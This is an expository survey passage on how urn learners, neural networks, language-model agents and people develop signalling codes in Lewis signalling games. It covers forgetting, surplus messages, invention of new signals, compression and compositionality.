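| 1 / 2 | 76.0% | – |

Punishment helps because it weakens habits that work only some of the time, such as answering a message used for two states with the act that suits only one of them. The right amount depends on the size of the game. With eight states, agents at first guess right one time in eight, so if a failure removes as many balls as a success adds, early successes are erased before the agents can build on them. About a fifth of the runs with equal reward and punishment ended with a success rate below 50%, which never happened without punishment.

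Forgetting works more reliably. Barrett multiplied every count after every round by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. In a hundred runs each with three, four and eight states, every run approached perfect success, though some stayed at the partial-pooling level for a long time first. Factors closer to 1 also worked but took longer. With factors between 0.95 and 1.05, the four-state game needed ten million rounds. The disturbance has to grow with the counts in the urns. Adding noise only to the messages did not help. Forgetting probably works for the reason Huttegger gave for drift in populations. Random changes in the counts eventually make one of two synonyms fall out of use, and the sender can then use the spare message for one of the states that share a message.

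Todd, Steinert-Threlkeld and Potts (2020), in *Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents*, used a cruder method in a harder game, where the agents also had to agree on which symbol meant "not". Every thousand learning events, the researchers scaled down all the accumulated rewards in proportion, so the agents' choice probabilities stayed the same but each new reward counted for more. Success dipped after each reset but quickly recovered, and Todd and colleagues found that resets often freed agents from poor codes. With sixteen states, groups of five agents reached an average peak success rate of 83.5%, whereas a group that never used negation could not have exceeded 50%.

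Players who remember only the last round of each kind are the opposite extreme from urn learners. Argiento and colleagues mention, but do not analyse, a rule under which a player repeats the previous choice if it succeeded the last time the same situation came up, and otherwise chooses at random. Players who follow this rule always reach a signalling system, whatever the number of states, provided that there are as many messages as states and every state keeps turning up. The sender holds only one message for each state, so if two states share a message, some other message is free. At least one of the two states must then fail, because the receiver answers the shared message with a single act. After that failure the sender may happen to pick the free message while the receiver happens to keep the old act. Once every state has its own message, the receiver needs only to hit on the right act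 for each. Such a sequence always has some chance of occurring, so one eventually does. The players then never fail, and so never change their choices.

This player cannot maintain the mixture of synonyms that traps the urn learner. It also learns quickly. With two equally likely states, solving for the average wait from each of the sixteen pairs of rules gives an average of 11.25 rounds to reach a perfect code from a random start. However, a single mistake can break a perfect code, because both players then choose again at random and have only a one in four chance of both returning to their old choices. A player with a million balls in the urn would hardly change its behaviour after one mistake. Argiento and colleagues regard the urn's memory as neither too long nor too short, and give this as a reason for using urns to model learning. Barrett's stuck runs suggest that it is still too long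 when there are more than two states.

In 1998, Yoella Bereby-Meyer and Erev fitted a learning rule to human choices. The rule forgets slightly after each round and judges each payoff against a reference point that moves with past payoffs, so success reinforces a choice less once it is normal. With their parameters, all 617 of Barrett's simulations of the three-state game ended above 99% success after ten million rounds. Barrett concludes that this explains why people might be expected to arrive at signalling systems. But when he lowered the starting weights from 27 to 3, so that early rewards counted for more, the players did better at first and 5% of the runs got stuck. No experiment with people lasts ten million rounds, so only the early part of a run can be compared with human play.

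### How neural networks learn the game

An urn learner keeps a separate count for every state, so whatever it finds out about red circles is useless for red squares. A neural network uses the same adjustable numbers, its parameters, for all stimuli, and so it can carry over what it learns. The sender is then a network that takes in a stimulus s and gives out probabilities σ(m | s) for the messages. The receiver is a second network, which takes in a message m and, in the version where it has to reconstruct the stimulus, gives out probabilities ρ(s | m) for every stimulus that it might have been. Training lowers the average loss

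L = − E[log ρ(s | m)]

which is small when the receiver gives a high probability to the true stimulus.

Training the receiver is ordinary supervised learning, because each message comes with a correct answer. The sender's case is harder. Its message is a discrete choice, and nobody can compute how the loss would change if the sender had sent "slightly more" of one word. One solution is a policy gradient, which estimates the right direction from samples:

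∇ E[r] = E[ r · ∇ log σ(m | s) ]

Here r is the reward, and ∇ gives the direction in which to change the sender's parameters. After each round, the method makes the message just sent more likely in proportion to its reward, which is close to adding a ball to an urn. In the two-state game with every probability at ½, the true gradient is zero, because changing the sender's rule gains nothing while the receiver ignores the message. Chance in the first draws has to break the tie, as it does with the urns. The other common solution is a differentiable approximation, usually the Gumbel-softmax. During training, the sender emits a blend, such as 90% of one symbol and 10% of another, so the receiver's error can flow back through it into the sender's parameters. The experimenter then sharpens the blend until it is almost a single symbol, and tests the agents on discrete messages.

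Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, showed that the loss has two parts. For any given sender there is a best possible receiver, who applies Bayes' rule to the sender's habits:

ρ*(s | m) = P(s) σ(m | s) ÷ Σ P(s′) σ(m | s′)

where the sum runs over all stimuli s′. Adding and subtracting log ρ* inside the loss splits it:

L = H(S | M) + E[ D(ρ* ‖ ρ) ]

The first term, the information loss, is the uncertainty about the stimulus that remains once the message is known. It equals the total uncertainty about the stimulus minus the mutual information, so it is zero when every message picks out one stimulus. The second term, the co-adaptation loss, measures how far the actual receiver's probabilities are from the best ones. (D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss that comes from using the wrong probabilities.)

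Take the four equally likely shapes, and a sender who names only the colour. On learning "red", the best receiver gives probability ½ to the red circle and ½ to the red square, so the information loss is 1 bit. Suppose that the actual receiver gives ¾ to the circle and ¼ to the square, and makes the same mistake with blue. Then

D = ½ log₂ (½ ÷ ¾) + ½ log₂ (½ ÷ ¼) ≈ 0.21

and the total loss is about 1.21 bits. Now suppose that the sender has a separate message for each shape and the receiver puts 70% on the right one. The information loss is zero, and the whole loss of −log₂ 0.7 ≈ 0.51 bits comes from co-adaptation. The receiver can reduce only the second term, while the sender affects both. If the receiver were always at its best, the sender would simply have to make its messages unambiguous. Since it is not, the sender also gains from messages that this particular receiver already finds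 easy to decode.

The split matters because agents train on a limited sample of stimuli and then meet new ones. Rita and colleagues distinguish two ways they can then fail. Suppose the agents have trained on the red circle, the red square and the blue circle, using a two-letter code for colour and form, and then meet a blue square. If the sender gives it the same name as the red square, the messages were unambiguous only for the training set, which is information overfitting. In co-adaptation overfitting, the sender names the blue square correctly, with the letter for blue and the letter for square, but the receiver fails because it has memorised the three training messages as wholes. Another receiver could still learn to read this code.

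To measure the two parts, Rita and colleagues froze both agents and trained a fresh receiver, the probe, on the sender's messages until it stopped improving. The probe's remaining loss estimates the information part, and the original receiver's loss minus the probe's estimates the co-adaptation part. They then varied how much the co-adaptation part influenced the sender. In one experiment they gave it less weight in the sender's objective. In another they re-initialised the receiver after every update to the sender, then trained it for a set number of steps or until its results on held-out stimuli stopped improving. The standard method, which trains both agents together continuously, consistently overfitted in the co-adaptation part, and controlling this overfitting produced codes that were more compositional and generalised better. Rita and colleagues trace to this overfitting some of the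 puzzling earlier results in which codes generalised without being compositional. Each probe requires training another network to convergence, so they recommend probing only for diagnosis.

Since then, agents built on large language models have learned much faster. In the 2026 experiment with Gemma 4 31B, for example, pairs built a working code within forty rounds. These models have already been trained on a great deal of human language, so their speed does not show how quickly a learner without language could begin to communicate. Experiments on people have the same limitation.

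### People who start with meaningless messages

Any hint of what a message might mean lets people coordinate at once. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) argue in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of such experiments, that players without these hints are unlikely to coordinate immediately, but may learn associations and so create the kind of precedent on which Lewis thought conventions could rest. Experimenters therefore take care to remove the hints.

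Blume, DeJong and colleagues (1998), in *Experimental evidence on the evolution of the meaning of messages*, were among the first to test this in the laboratory. Players in small groups met different partners, and in most sessions they saw what every other member of their group had chosen in all earlier rounds. Some treatments used abstract messages with scrambled labels, so that no ordinary meaning could carry over. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, reviewed an earlier version of this work and a related experiment. He reports that informative communication usually emerged with or without a common language, though more slowly without one. He adds that it is hard to stop people from bringing a common language into the laboratory.

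Bruner and colleagues made the task harder. Their players learned only the outcome of their own pair's round, so they could not work out what the whole group was doing, and they had no practice trial with familiar letters. The states were symbols such as @ and !, and the messages were symbols such as # and %, shown on the screen in a random order. The instructions referred to "role 1 participants" instead of senders, though they did call the sender's choice a signal. The researchers ran 20 sessions and paid each student $7 for turning up. So that every round mattered, they also paid for two rounds of a randomly chosen treatment, at $4 for a success and $1 for a failure. Players did not know the odds of the two symbols in advance, so a receiver could not decide from the start to guess the more common one.

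When the two symbols were equally likely, all four groups converged on a signalling system or something near it, and by the thirtieth round most players were following it. Different groups settled on different codes, which suggests that the symbols did not favour a particular code. Few groups were perfect. One sender kept sending the same message for both symbols although every receiver in the group read the messages correctly.

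With odds of 70 to 30, seven of the eight groups reached a signalling system or came close, and their receivers were right 90% of the time in the last ten rounds. The eighth group ignored the messages and succeeded about 70% of the time. At 90 to 10, four of the eight groups failed. One clearly pooled, and two others had half-formed codes. For those two, the frequencies Bruner and colleagues report for the last ten rounds imply success rates of about 86% and 87%, slightly below the 90% expected from always guessing the common symbol. In the fourth group, the receivers interpreted both messages consistently, but the senders gave the rare symbol its own message only a quarter of the time. Bruner and colleagues think this group would have done better to ignore the messages, but by their own figures its behaviour succeeds 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 92.5% of the time. These rates are all imprecise, because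 the rare symbol came up only about six times in each group's sixty plays over those rounds.

The three-state game gave the poorest results. Three of the ten groups reached a signalling system within sixty rounds, although most groups beat the 33% that comes from guessing. No group settled into partial pooling either. Every group did better in the last ten rounds than in the first ten, and the groups still seemed to be improving when the experiment ended, so we can infer little from the results about where people would end up. To see how long the task might take, Bruner and colleagues simulated the same design with twelve urn learners. On average, the learners took 6,789 rounds to reach 95% of the possible payoff with two equally likely states, and 43,993 rounds with three.

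Urns that start with one ball of each kind learn too slowly to describe people, who managed a usable two-state code in about thirty rounds. A rule of the same form could learn faster if each success added more balls, and Bruner and colleagues cite work by Blume and others in which reinforcement learning fitted human play in signalling games well. But the simulated players also did worse in the two-state games with unequal odds than in the three-state game, whereas people found those two-state games easier. Bruner and colleagues suggest that people, who already use language, may be inclined to try signalling before they have any evidence that it works. A player with that inclination soon hits on a good sending rule when there are two states, because there are only four rules to try, but three states allow twenty-seven.

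## What happens when there are more, or fewer, messages than things to talk about?

The theory so far has assumed exactly as many messages as states, which is rarely true in practice. An animal with two alarm calls may live among five kinds of predator. A sender who writes three-letter strings from a five-letter alphabet has 5³ = 125 possible messages, but may have only eight objects to name.

When there are fewer messages than states, the players cannot always succeed. Suppose there are N equally likely states and k messages, with k smaller than N, and each act suits only one state. A receiver with a fixed rule answers each message with one act, so it performs at most k different acts and succeeds in at most k states. The success rate therefore cannot exceed k/N. Randomising does not help, because a random rule is an average of fixed ones. If some states are likelier than others, the players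 do best to use one message for each of the k likeliest states, and their maximum success rate is the summed probability of those states. With probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, two messages allow 80% success and one allows 50%. Once there are as many messages as states, the maximum is 100%, and extra messages cannot raise it, though they can change what the players learn.

Skyrms simulated urn learners in small games with too many or too few messages. With three messages for two states, the learners always reached perfect success, about as fast as with two messages, and often kept two synonyms for one of the states. With two messages for three states, they always reached the highest possible success rate, ⅔. They did this by using one message for a single state and the other for the remaining two. For example, the sender used A for state 1 and B for states 2 and 3, and the receiver answered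 B sometimes with act 2 and sometimes with act 3. They could also have reached ⅔ if the receiver had always answered B with act 2 and the sender had failed in state 3 whichever message it sent, but this never happened in the simulations. As long as the sender uses B in states 2 and 3, the receiver's chance of adding a ball for either act is proportional to the number of balls for that act already in the urn. In an urn of this kind the proportions settle at some random value between 0 and 1, so the receiver keeps using both acts.

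A shared message does no harm if the states that share it call for the same act. Skyrms also gave the learners three states, two messages and only two acts. Act 1 earns 1 in state 1, 1 − e in state 2 and 0 in state 3, while act 2 earns 0, e and 1. If e is below ½, the sender should use one message for states 1 and 2 and keep the other for state 3. If e is above ½, state 2 belongs with state 3. The best average payoff is

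(2 + the larger of e and 1 − e) ÷ 3

This is 1 when e is 0 or 1 and ⅚ when e is ½. (A 2008 draft of Skyrms's book gives ⅔ when e is ½, which is inconsistent with the payoffs in that draft.) The simulated learners found the best grouping for every value of e.

### Which codes urn learners can end up with

In a diagram of the outcome, a line joins a state to a message if the players go on using that pairing successfully for ever. A state with two lines has synonyms, and a message with two lines is a bottleneck. Hu and colleagues proved that urn learners always settle on a pattern in which no line joins a state with synonyms to a bottleneck, which was their condition for partial pooling. They also proved that the learners can settle on any such pattern in which each state and each message has at least one line. Huttegger and colleagues put the condition in terms of groups of states and messages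 connected by lines. Each group must contain only one state or only one message.

The reason lies in a quantity that Hu and colleagues call the efficiency of a link:

y(s, m) = x(s, m) ÷ [x(s) · x(m)]

Here x(s, m) is the link's share of all the balls, x(s) is the combined share of the links from state s, and x(m) is the combined share of the links to message m. Let H be the average efficiency over the balls. A link's share tends to grow if its efficiency is above H and to shrink if it is below. The pair's success rate is H/N.

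Suppose two states both use the same two messages, and out of a hundred balls the four links have 26, 24, 24 and 26. The two larger links have an efficiency of 0.26 ÷ (0.5 · 0.5) = 1.04, and the two smaller ones have 0.96. The average is just over 1, so the larger links grow and the smaller ones shrink until each state has its own message. Now suppose messages A and B are both synonyms for state 1 and serve no other state. Then x(1, A) = x(A), so the efficiency of the link is 1 ÷ x(1). The same holds for B, however the sender divides its use between them. Neither synonym has an advantage, so both can last. By the same argument, several states can go on sharing one message as long as none of them has another.

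The success rate follows from the pattern alone. In a group with one state and several messages, the players always succeed when that state comes up, which happens in 1/N of rounds. In a group with one message and several states, the receiver answers with act 1 with some probability, with act 2 with another, and so on, and these probabilities add up to 1. Each state comes up in 1/N of rounds, so the group contributes

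1/N · (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …) = 1/N

Every group adds 1/N to the success rate, whatever its size, so the rate is the number of groups divided by N, the number of states. Hu and colleagues give an example with a success rate of 80%, which corresponds to four groups among five states. The partial pooling code for three states has two groups and succeeds ⅔ of the time.

This rule also explains Skyrms's results. If there are at least two states and two messages, there must be at least two groups, because a single group would contain several of each. There can be no more groups than there are states or messages, whichever is fewer. In both of his mismatched games the smaller number is two, so the learners must end up with exactly two groups and reach the ceiling.

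With three or more states, surplus messages do not guarantee success, but they increase the share of patterns that succeed. For three states and three messages, six of the patterns that Hu and colleagues allow are signalling systems and nine are partial pooling. With four messages, 36 patterns give perfect success and 12 do not. With five, 150 do and 15 do not. These counts are not probabilities. With three messages, most of the patterns are partial pooling, but most of Barrett's simulated runs reached a signalling system.

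### Inventing a new message

Partial pooling lasts because every message already has a use, which suggests letting the sender make up new ones. In *Inventing new signals*, Alexander, Skyrms and Zabell (2012) added invention to the urn model and found that it helps agents avoid both pooling and partial pooling. One ball in the urn stands for "something new". A sender who draws it sends a message that nobody has used before, so the receiver has to guess how to respond. If the guess is right, the new message receives its first reward.

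The efficiency formula shows why this helps. Take the three-state game, with states 1 and 2 sharing m₁ and state 3 using both m₂ and m₃. Each group produces half of the successes, so x(3) = ½, x(m₁) = ½ and H = 2. Suppose that state 1 has a quarter of all the balls. The sender now has three ways to experiment:

| Experiment | Efficiency of the new link | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A brand-new message in state 1 | 1 ÷ ¼ = 4 | Above 2, so it tends to spread |
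| A brand-new message in state 3 | 1 ÷ ½ = 2 | Equal to H, so it can linger as another synonym |
| The old message m₃ in state 1 | close to 0 | Far below 2, so it tends to die out |

The last figure is low because m₃ already has many balls linking it to state 3, so a receiver who sees it will almost certainly respond with act 3. An unused message is therefore more likely than a spare synonym to become the signal for a state that lacks one.

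The sender invents new messages less often as its urns fill. If every draw earned a reward, each of the sender's urns would be a Hoppe–Pólya urn. With a special ball of weight 1, the chance that the next message is new after n draws would then be 1/(n + 1), and the expected number of different messages would be about 7.5 after a thousand draws and 14.4 after a million. Setting the special ball's weight to zero gives the ordinary urn model, in which the set of messages is fixed.

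The number of states can also grow. In a 2014 model by Alexander, players discover new states while they are still learning to signal. *Signaling in an Unknown World* builds on this model to study which messages change over time. In its model, common messages change less than rare ones because they are less exposed to random drift. Human languages also show this pattern.

### Why spare messages help, and when they do not

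A large fixed stock of messages can do some of the work of invention. Suppose that a sender has eight objects to name and picks a message for each at random from k messages. The probability that no two objects share a message is

k · (k − 1) · … · (k − 7) ÷ k⁸

If one pair of objects shares a message, seven messages are in use. A sender who then picks a replacement at random has a (k − 7)/k chance of choosing an unused one.

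| Messages available | Random code has no collisions | Random replacement is free |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.24% | 12.5% |
| 25 | 28.6% | 72% |
| 64 | 63% | 89% |

With exactly eight messages, nearly every random start contains a collision, and most attempts to fix it create another. Surplus messages make collisions rarer and easier to fix. But a sender with many messages may keep switching between them, so the receiver gets little experience with any one.

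In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) tested both effects with pairs of agents running on the language model gpt-5.4-mini. There were eight objects, one for each combination of color (red or blue), shape (circle or square) and size (small or large). In each of 200 rounds, both agents saw the same four of these objects, but only the sender knew which was the target. The sender wrote a string of two or three letters, the receiver guessed, and both then learned the target and the outcome. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The model's parameters never changed, so the agents could learn only from the text the software gave them each round.

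That text always included the last twenty rounds. Talebirad and colleagues compared five designs that differed in what else the agents could consult. For this comparison, they fixed messages at three letters from a three-letter alphabet, which gave 27 possible messages, and ran each design three times.

| What the agents had besides the last 20 rounds | Success in rounds 151–200 |
|---|---|
| A public table of the pairings that had worked, compiled by the software | 0.83 |
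| Nothing | 0.66 |
| A private notebook of up to 150 words, rewritten every round | 0.65 |
| A private list with ten slots, with at most one change per round | 0.53 |
| The same list and a separate note for general rules | 0.46 |

The public table did best, but it also meant the agents didn't have to remember for themselves. The private list did worse than no list, because old and conflicting entries piled up and the agents couldn't remove them. The note for general rules didn't help, because by round 30 it only repeated the agents' instructions. The notebook reached 0.77 in rounds 101–150 but then fell back, and did no better than the twenty-round window at this capacity. Talebirad and colleagues found from the notebooks that senders gave the same string to different objects as the run went on, which undid what the receivers had learned.

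The notebook's advantage appeared when they varied the capacity from 4 to 125. The next table gives results for one run per setting, again for the last fifty rounds, grouped by string length.

| String length | Letters in the alphabet | Capacity | With notebook | Window only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 5 | 25 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
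| 3 | 2 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 4 | 64 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 5 | 125 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

Agents with a notebook did better with each larger alphabet. Agents without one peaked at a capacity of 25 and dropped to 0.52 at 64, where every object shared its usual message with at least one other. Talebirad and colleagues repeated three of the settings. At capacity 25, agents with a notebook averaged 0.867 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.023, and agents without one averaged 0.747. At 64, the averages were 0.760 with a notebook and 0.580 without. At 8, both designs averaged 0.542 over eight runs each.

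They describe the outcomes at capacity 8 as split. A run either succeeded at least 66% of the time or stayed at or below 56%, and the outcome seemed to depend on the objects that came up in the first rounds. Their explanation, which the replacement column above illustrates, is that an early collision usually lasts because the two agents have to find the one idle message and agree on it. The evidence for a split is weak, though. The two kinds of run differ by five right answers out of fifty, and luck alone could produce a gap of about that size between two equally good pairs. The evidence that the notebook agents do worse at 8 than at 25 is stronger (p = 0.024 in an exact permutation test).

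That difference may not be due to capacity, however. The agents with a capacity of 8 wrote three-letter messages and those with 25 wrote two-letter ones, and at similar capacities longer messages went with lower success, as in the settings with 25 and 27 messages. A capacity of 9 with two letters gave 0.68 in the single run with a notebook, against 0.40 for a capacity of 8 with three letters, and one extra message is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The drop at 64 without a notebook is also uncertain. It occurred in two of three runs, and Talebirad and colleagues say they cannot tell it apart from noise. They present their results as indicative because they used one model and mostly one run per setting.

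If the drop is real, a shortage of history does not seem to be the cause. A window of twenty rounds contains each of the eight objects 2.5 times on average, and misses any given object only (7/8)²⁰ ≈ 7% of the time. This holds at every capacity, so a sender who stuck to one message per object could almost always look it up. Talebirad and colleagues tested this by varying the window at capacity 64. Agents without a notebook scored 0.50, 0.34, 0.52 and 0.52 with windows of 5, 10, 20 and 40 rounds, while a pair with a notebook and a window of only 10 rounds scored 0.94. At capacity 25, success rose in both designs as the window grew to twenty rounds, then dipped at forty. These figures come from single runs too, but they fit the view that agents need somewhere to write down a settled code, and that more raw history is a poor substitute when there are many possible messages.

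### What the candidates contribute

In the game studied by Talebirad and colleagues, both agents saw the same four of eight objects in each round, so four messages can be enough for perfect success. Suppose the agents agree on a fixed ranking of all eight objects. The sender can then use one message for "the highest-ranked object here", another for the next, and so on. The same message stands for different objects in different rounds. Talebirad and colleagues describe three bits, or eight messages, as a hard floor for any code that ignores the context.

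The agents fell far short of this. The instructions discouraged it by calling for the same string for the same object and different strings for different objects. Some pairs still used the context, but more loosely. In its notebook, one sender assigned letters to colours, forms and sizes, and planned to name colour and form first, adding size only if needed. Its receiver succeeded 88% of the time.

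The shared candidates also make a faulty code much less costly, which changes how to read the results at capacity 8. If the sender uses a random but unchanging code with k messages and the receiver knows it, the receiver fails only when another candidate happens to have the target's message and the receiver picks the wrong one. The success rate is then

k/4 · [1 − (1 − 1/k)⁴]

For k = 8 this is about 83%, and for k = 25 about 94%. The agents with eight messages averaged 54%, so collisions in a fixed code account for less than half of their failures. Most of the rest must come from senders who did not keep to a code or receivers who had not learned it. Talebirad and colleagues attribute more of the failures to the senders, most of whom used six or fewer distinct messages for the eight objects. But six messages would still allow 89% success if two pairs of objects each shared a message and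 the sender never changed its code.

Zhang (2024) argues in *A Combinatorial Approach to Neural Emergent Communication* that neural networks trained from scratch rarely need more than one or two symbols in referential games with photographs, which would explain why their messages stay simple. If the target is a red triangle, "red" is enough when no other candidate is red, but the sender must convey both colour and shape when the candidates include a red square and a blue triangle. In a 2017 experiment by Serhii Havrylov and Ivan Titov, the receiver had to find one photograph among 128. A single symbol gave about 60% success, and going from two symbols to three brought no significant gain. Zhang's explanation is that the photographs show so many kinds of thing that the target is usually the only one of its kind. With 10,000 equally common kinds, the chance that any of the 127 other pictures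 shows the same kind of thing as the target is 1.3%. With the 80 kinds that the dataset labels, it would be about 80%, so the argument depends on how finely the agents divide up the pictures.

To control the difficulty, Zhang made artificial images with 20 attributes, each with four possible values, and wrote an algorithm that finds the smallest set of attribute values that singles out a target among 64 candidates. One dataset contained only rounds that needed two values, and another only rounds that needed three. The agents had 80 symbols, one for each attribute value, and Zhang varied the maximum message length from one to five symbols. Agents limited to two symbols scored about 25 percentage points below agents with the best message length when two values were needed, and about 50 points below when three were needed. The agents therefore made more use of longer messages when the candidates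 were harder to tell apart.

The agents also gained from messages longer than the minimum. The algorithm has access to all the candidates, but in the game as Zhang describes it the sender sees only the target. It cannot tell which two attributes will single the target out, so it does best to mention more. With a single symbol, the agents succeeded about 35% of the time on the easier dataset. The number of available messages did not limit them, since a code that divided all possible images at random into 80 equal classes would have let the receiver succeed about 69% of the time. But such a code follows no visible feature and is presumably hard for two networks to discover together.

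Training thus affects how much of a channel neural agents can use. According to a summary by Talebirad and colleagues, Cinjon Resnick and colleagues (2020) linked the structure of neural agents' codes to the size of both the channel and the networks, and argued for an intermediate range of settings instead of a single best value. An oversized vocabulary can even remove the need for conversation. In a question-and-answer game by Satwik Kottur and colleagues (2017), agents with such a vocabulary gave each object its own symbol.

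### Bottlenecks as compression

So far a shared message has counted as a defect, because a receiver who picks the wrong act earns nothing. If an act that is nearly right earns something, sharing can be sensible. Most languages don't have separate words for every shade of red, and some have number words only for one, two, three and "many".

Carlsson, Dubhashi and Johansson (2021), in *Learning Approximate and Exact Numeral Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, had pairs of small neural networks communicate about the numbers from 1 to 20 with ten words. The reward fell with the distance between the true number and the guess, in one version by 0.05 for each step. If only exact answers had counted and all numbers had been equally likely, pairs could have succeeded at most 50% of the time. All numbers were equally likely in some conditions, and small numbers were more likely in others, as in English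 texts. Carlsson and colleagues trained 6,000 pairs in each condition for a million rounds per pair.

The agents did not have to use all ten words, and they generally used fewer the more the odds favoured small numbers. The ceiling for unequal odds suggests why. If the numbers had probabilities of ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, words for the three most likely numbers would cover 87.5% of cases, and a fourth word would add only 6.25 points. Words for rare numbers bring little reward, and the agents get little practice with them. Carlsson and colleagues measured how surprised a listener who knew the sender's habits would be, on average, to learn the true number. For the number of words they used, the agents' systems came close to the lowest possible average surprise. With skewed odds, their average surprise was also close to that of number systems from 21 human languages.

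Counting words is a crude measure of how complex a code is, since a synonym adds a word without adding any information. A finer measure comes from the information bottleneck, a theory of compression. Here complexity is the mutual information between what the sender has in mind and the word it sends, and accuracy is the mutual information between the word and the true state. An efficient code minimises

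complexity − β · accuracy

for some β of at least 1, where a larger β puts more weight on accuracy. For each level of accuracy there is a minimum complexity, and the vocabularies of human languages lie close to that minimum in several domains, including colour. By this measure a synonym costs nothing, because swapping one word for an equivalent one does not change what a listener learns.

Imel, Futrell and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-based imitation dynamics can yield efficiently compressed population-level vocabularies*, asked whether players who care only about payoffs would end up near this limit. They simulated large populations of senders and receivers with 100 states, the numbers from 0 to 99, and 100 words. Everyone perceives numbers with some blur, so that 50 may look like 49 or 51, and people copy the habits of others in proportion to how well those habits pay, again with some blur.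 The payoff for interpreting x as x′ is

exp(−γ (x − x′)²)

An error of ten still earns 0.90 when γ = 0.001, but an error of one earns almost nothing when γ = 10. Imel and colleagues ran the simulation 800 times, with a hundred values of γ and eight random starts for each.

The populations settled on codes in which each word covered a range of neighbouring numbers, and these codes came very close to the theoretical limit. A higher γ led to more words with narrower ranges. Randomly shuffled versions of the same codes did much worse, as did Nowak and Krakauer's older model of evolving vocabularies. The payoffs don't reward simplicity, so it is not obvious why the codes were no more complex than necessary. Imel and colleagues suggest that blurred copying softens the boundaries between words and so keeps complexity down.

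Blurred copying also seems to have limited how much the words conveyed. With 100 words available, a population could have given every number its own word. Naming a number exactly takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, but because the senders' perception is blurred, even that code would convey only about 4.61 bits about the true number. No population reached 4 bits, which is what sixteen equally common categories with sharp boundaries would convey. Populations under more pressure to be precise (higher γ) also fell further short of the best possible trade-off.

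## Does the order of symbols within a message matter?

A sender who fills L places from k symbols has k to the power L messages available, but only if the receiver takes notice of order. Suppose that the receiver registers how many of each symbol arrived and not where they stood. It can then tell apart only

(k + L − 1)! ÷ [L! · (k − 1)!]

messages. With two symbols and three places there are eight strings, and such a receiver sorts them into four kinds, according to whether they contain three As, two, one or none.

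| Symbols | Length | Messages if order counts | Messages if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 125 | 35 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 11 |

If eight equally likely states each have their own three-letter string of As and Bs, a receiver that ignores order can succeed at most half the time. In the two-letter code for the four shapes, where the first letter gives the colour and the second the form, a red square is AB and a blue circle is BA. A receiver that ignores order can't tell these two apart and succeeds at most 75% of the time.

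A sender can avoid relying on symbol order by using more symbols. If A means red, B blue, C circle and D square, then AC and CA both describe a red circle. Such a code needs a separate symbol for every value of every feature, so two features with a hundred values each require 200 symbols. An ordered code can use the same hundred symbols in both positions.

### Two senders as two positions

Jeffrey Barrett devised a game with two-part messages. It has four equally likely states, four acts and two senders. Both senders see the state, and each sends one of two messages. The receiver knows which message came from which sender, so the two senders act like the two positions in a string. In the urn version, each sender has one urn for each state, and the receiver has one for each of the four possible pairs of messages.

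To see how a position comes to mark a feature, suppose that the first sender already sends one message for the two red shapes and the other for the two blue ones. When the message for red arrives, only the red circle and the red square remain possible. The second sender and the receiver are then playing the ordinary two-state game, and they succeed more often if the second message separates circles from squares. The same goes for blue shapes. But the senders' urns for red and blue shapes are separate, so chance determines the outcome of each smaller game independently. Half the time, the second sender ends up with one message for both circles and the other for both squares, and its position marks form. Otherwise, the same message means "circle" after red and "square" after blue.

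Even when objects have features such as colour and form, the game gives learners no reason to base their code on them. The four shapes can be split into two pairs by colour, by form, or crosswise, with the red circle and blue square in one pair. A signalling system is possible whenever the two senders use different splits. There are six such combinations, and each sender can label its pairs in two ways, so there are 24 signalling systems. In eight of them, one sender reports colour and the other form. The urns treat all four states alike, so learners who reach a signalling system reach one of these eight a third of the time. Barrett's states are abstract and have no colour or form, so any two different splits count equally as features.

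### What is left when one part is lost

A code is compositional if the meaning of a whole message follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they are combined. Finished codes in Barrett's game seem to be compositional. The word for red gives 1 bit about each red shape and rules out the blue ones. The word for circle likewise gives 1 bit about each circle and rules out the other forms. Together they give 2 bits about the red circle and rule out the rest.

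LaCroix (2022), in *Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals*, objects that only the senders' half of the code works this way. Suppose the first sender replaces "red" with a new word, such as the French "rouge" (Freeborn's example), and uses it exactly as before. The word for circle has not changed, so a receiver who understands the parts should still know that "rouge circle" means a circle of some colour. But the receiver in Barrett's game has urns only for complete pairs, and it has never seen this pair, so it starts again with an equal chance of each act.

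| Message | Bits before the change | Bits after, urns for pairs only | Bits after, parts understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red (now "rouge") circle | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Red (now "rouge") square | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue circle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Blue square | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

The receiver loses one bit on average instead of the expected half a bit. Its success rate drops from 100% to 62.5%, while a receiver that still understood "circle" and "square" would succeed 75% of the time.

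LaCroix makes the same argument about adding a word. Someone who knows "pick up" and "the book" but not "put down" should still gather that "put down the book" is about the book, but these receivers would not. He extends the objection to a model of combined signals by Thom Scott-Phillips and Richard Blythe, and concludes that it is a mistake to explain the evolution of compositional language by syntax alone.

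The calculation is right, but it depends on how the modeller arranged the urns. A receiver with no urn for "circle" cannot store a meaning for "circle". The senders also learn one state at a time. LaCroix calls the signals compositional for the senders, which is true of the code they end up with but not of how they learned it.

In Michael Franke's models, a reward for one message also strengthens the response to similar messages, so what a receiver learns about "red circle" affects its response to "blue circle". LaCroix says that such a receiver still loses the information in any string that contains a new word. Freeborn says that the receiver in an earlier version of the model keeps the known word's contribution. They seem to disagree about whether rewards for similar messages count towards a message that did not exist when the receiver earned them. Freeborn's objection to the models is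 that the modeller has to tell the agents in advance which messages are similar.

### Receivers that learn from the parts

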